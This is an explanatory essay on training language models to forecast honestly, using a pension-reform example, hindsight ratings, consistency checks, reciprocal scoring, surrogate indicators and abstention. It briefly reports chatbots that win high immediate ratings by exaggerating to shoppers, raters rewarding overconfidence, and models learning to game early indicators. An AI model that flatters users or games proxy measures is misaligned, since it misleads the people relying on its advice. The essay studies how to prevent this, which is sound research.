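Liang and colleagues scored each purchase from −1, for a product that didn't meet the shopper's requirement, to 1, for the cheapest one that did. Buying nothing scored 0. When they trained Llama 2 7B on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average purchase scored −0.71. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was 0.41, but the average purchase scored 0.18.

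They then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning about the product | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Shoppers who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally until they learned what they had bought. The greater honesty also carried over slightly to a separate set of tests for invented information, where the Llama 3 model's accuracy was 44% before either kind of training, 50% after hindsight training and 43% after training on immediate ratings.

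The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate to discourage false promises. The simulator's input leaves out what the chatbot told the shopper, so exaggerating can't improve the simulated outcome. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large model that ran the simulation with the small Llama 2 model itself, purchases still scored 0.12.

But in the shop, a table of product features contains the truth about each television. No such table exists for the pension reform, so the simulator must rely on its own estimate. If it also puts the chance of success at 90%, the reform will succeed in about 90 of 100 simulated futures, and raters who see those futures will approve of the model's 90% forecast. Simulated hindsight would discourage the model from telling a hopeful minister 99%, but it wouldn't correct an error in the 90% estimate.

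Real consequences would correct it, but only after 20 years, and they may be visible for only some choices. In the human study, shoppers who bought nothing received no further information, so their ratings couldn't show whether a chatbot had talked them out of buying a good television.

### Forecasts that have to fit together

If a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of not winning, we can tell before the election that at least one forecast is wrong. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built ten such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. One requires the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A happens, to equal the probability of both.

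They measured each contradiction by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If the model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This is zero when p and q add up to 1. It is about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this check on 58% of questions from forecasting sites.

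More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. On questions from forecasting sites, the correlation between the average betting loss and the Brier score was 0.62, and for the check on conditional probabilities it was 0.92. On questions written from news, the figures were 0.49 and 0.71. For the check on opposites, the correlation on news questions was −0.36, so forecasters who were more consistent on that check were, if anything, less accurate. Some of the overall correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. Still, the checks give an immediate result for questions about 2028, and Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 of them.

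Forecasts can easily be consistent but wrong. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance passes several of the checks. The pension model passes the check on opposites if it gives success a 90% chance and failure 10%, although the right figures are 70% and 30%.

Forcing forecasts to agree with each other doesn't help much either. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. This improved consistency on the targeted checks, but didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. To see why, suppose the true chance of success is 70%, and a model gives 50% to success and 60% to failure. Lowering both by five points, to 45% and 55%, makes them add up to 100%. But the average squared error, measured against the true probabilities, falls only from 0.065 to 0.0625, and the forecast of success moves further from the truth.

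Consistency can also improve in one respect and worsen in another. After Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster on outcomes, its contradictions about whether two events would both happen fell by 75% on the betting measure, but its contradictions about events and their opposites rose by 46%.

Consistency checks can help a model that uses a relevant fact when answering one version of a question but overlooks it in another, though they can't supply a fact that the model overlooks every time.

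### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring forecasters against one another. An organizer recruits people with strong records, splits them into two separate groups, and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. Someone who expects the other group to research the question honestly can best predict its median by doing the same.

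Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. They randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary scoring against outcomes, or to a control group with no incentive for accuracy. The two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. In a second study, two teams of superforecasters estimated how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. They had to assume each policy took effect immediately, so that their estimates wouldn't reflect the circumstances that might lead a government to adopt it. The teams reached similar estimates, and Karger and colleagues judge that the resulting recommendations look sound in hindsight. This is weaker evidence than the first study provided, because nobody knows how many people would have died without each policy.

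When forecasters are rewarded for agreeing, the obvious danger is that they settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. If all three say zero, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if two of them know that the third always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

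Reciprocal scoring can also penalize forecasters for using private knowledge. Suppose a forecaster has read an untranslated article that points to 30%, but she expects the other group to say 70%. She scores best by saying 70%. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

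Fifty copies of one language model wouldn't give the same protection, because they learned from the same text and so tend to miss the same things. If every copy gives the pension reform 90%, each one earns a perfect score.

Both studies used human forecasters, and a developer could train a model to predict their median forecast instead of another model's. This would add information wherever the forecasters had some that the model lacked, but it would also pass on the mistakes that good forecasters share. Top forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, and reciprocal scoring would have rewarded them for agreeing with one another.

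Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, nonetheless recommend the method for long-range questions that are hard to score objectively. They argue that modest gains, even if limited to planning one to five years ahead, would save enough lives to justify the effort.

### Early signs of late outcomes

A developer who can't wait 20 years to observe a deficit might score forecasts on something measurable within two years, such as how many people over 60 are still working. This measurement provides new evidence about what the reform did, unlike a simulation or a consistency check.

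An early indicator can substitute for the final outcome if the policy affects that outcome only through the indicator, and if the link between the two, which researchers have to learn from older cases, still holds. Suppose that after past reforms, each extra percentage point of employment among people over 60 went with a deficit smaller by 0.1% of national income. A new reform raises their employment by 3 points, so the indicator predicts that the deficit will shrink by 0.3%. But the reform also pushes many people with bad backs onto disability benefits, which cost 0.2%. The deficit actually shrinks by 0.1%, while a model trained on the indicator would learn to predict 0.3%.

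For example, in the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared some of these drugs with a placebo, more of the patients taking the drugs died.

Several indicators together can work much better than one, because they cover more of the ways a policy acts. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang tested this in *The Surrogate Index* (2019), using a job-training experiment in California. They found that employment records from the first year and a half were enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years. They could confirm this only because the nine years had already passed. With a new kind of programme, researchers would have to assume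 that the relationship between early and later employment still held.

The risk grows if the model also recommends policies. A developer who rewards it for good early indicators teaches it to look for policies that improve the indicators, even if they improve nothing else.

### Grading the reasoning

Raters can also grade how a model reached its forecast, an approach that works well in mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on human ratings of about 800,000 individual steps in a model's solutions. The solution it scored highest among many attempts was correct for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers. Rating the steps helps because a wrong method sometimes produces the right answer.

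A mathematical step follows from the previous one or it doesn't, and a competent rater can tell. The steps in a forecast are less uniform. Suppose the pension model reasons as follows:

| Step | Can a rater check it? |
|---|---|
| Seven of ten similar reforms reduced the deficit | Yes, from the records |
| This government has a larger majority than most | Yes |
| A larger majority makes a reform harder to reverse | Partly, from past cases |
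| The chance of success is therefore 90%, not 70% | No |

Checking the first two steps brings in outside facts and could catch an invented statistic. But the error is entirely in the last step, where the model estimates how much a large majority matters. A rater can only judge whether 90% sounds reasonable, which is how raters came to prefer overconfident answers. If the rater also thinks a large majority nearly guarantees success, training will strengthen the mistake.

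In the psychology experiments on learning from cues, feedback on reasoning helped people more than outcomes alone did. But the experimenters had designed those tasks, so they knew how much weight each cue deserved. Nobody knows the right weight for a parliamentary majority in pension reform. The trial in Kenya's clinics also showed that work graders prefer doesn't always measurably improve results.

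### Declining to answer

A model could instead learn to say that it can't answer a question well. This is different from saying 50%, which is an excellent forecast for a coin toss because long experience supports it. For questions like the pension forecast, no record shows whether the model's numbers are reliable.

Chandak and colleagues suggest replacing any answer whose stated probability is below 10% with "I do not know". This would catch many answers about facts the model never learned, but it would let the 90% pension forecast through, because the rule relies on stated confidence even when that confidence is wrong.

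Developers can set the threshold more carefully if they have questions with known answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests methods that choose a threshold to keep the error rate among answered questions below a fixed limit. The thresholds didn't reliably carry over to other questions. When the researchers applied a threshold set on a broad exam to a school science test, Qwen and Gemma models answered none of the questions. The methods needed some questions with known answers from the new subject, which the pension adviser lacks.

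Ordinary outcome-based training doesn't teach abstention either, since a right-or-wrong reward never scores abstaining higher than guessing. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a test on which language models struggled to abstain when they should have, and often did worse after being trained to reason.

For questions that eventually resolve, a developer could score abstention by comparing it with the base rate. Suppose that 70% of some kind of reform succeeds. A model that abstains receives the Brier score of a 70% forecast. A model that answers receives its own Brier score plus a charge of 0.01. If the true probability is q and the model states it, answering improves its expected score by

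(q − 0.7)² − 0.01.

This is positive only when q is more than 10 percentage points from the base rate, so the model does best by answering only in those cases. A model that forecasts 90% when the true probability is 70% loses 0.05 on average compared with abstaining, and over many such questions it would learn to abstain.

A developer cannot score a model's forecast for the 20-year reform itself in this way. But the developer can score whether the model correctly describes the evidence behind that forecast, such as how many comparable reforms have known results and whether anyone has scored forecasts that far ahead. A rater can look up the answers, and Kahneman and Klein recommend asking similar questions about human experts. A model trained this way would learn nothing new about pensions, but it could tell the minister that seven of ten similar reforms worked, and that nobody has tested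 whether its own forecasts are more accurate than that rate alone.
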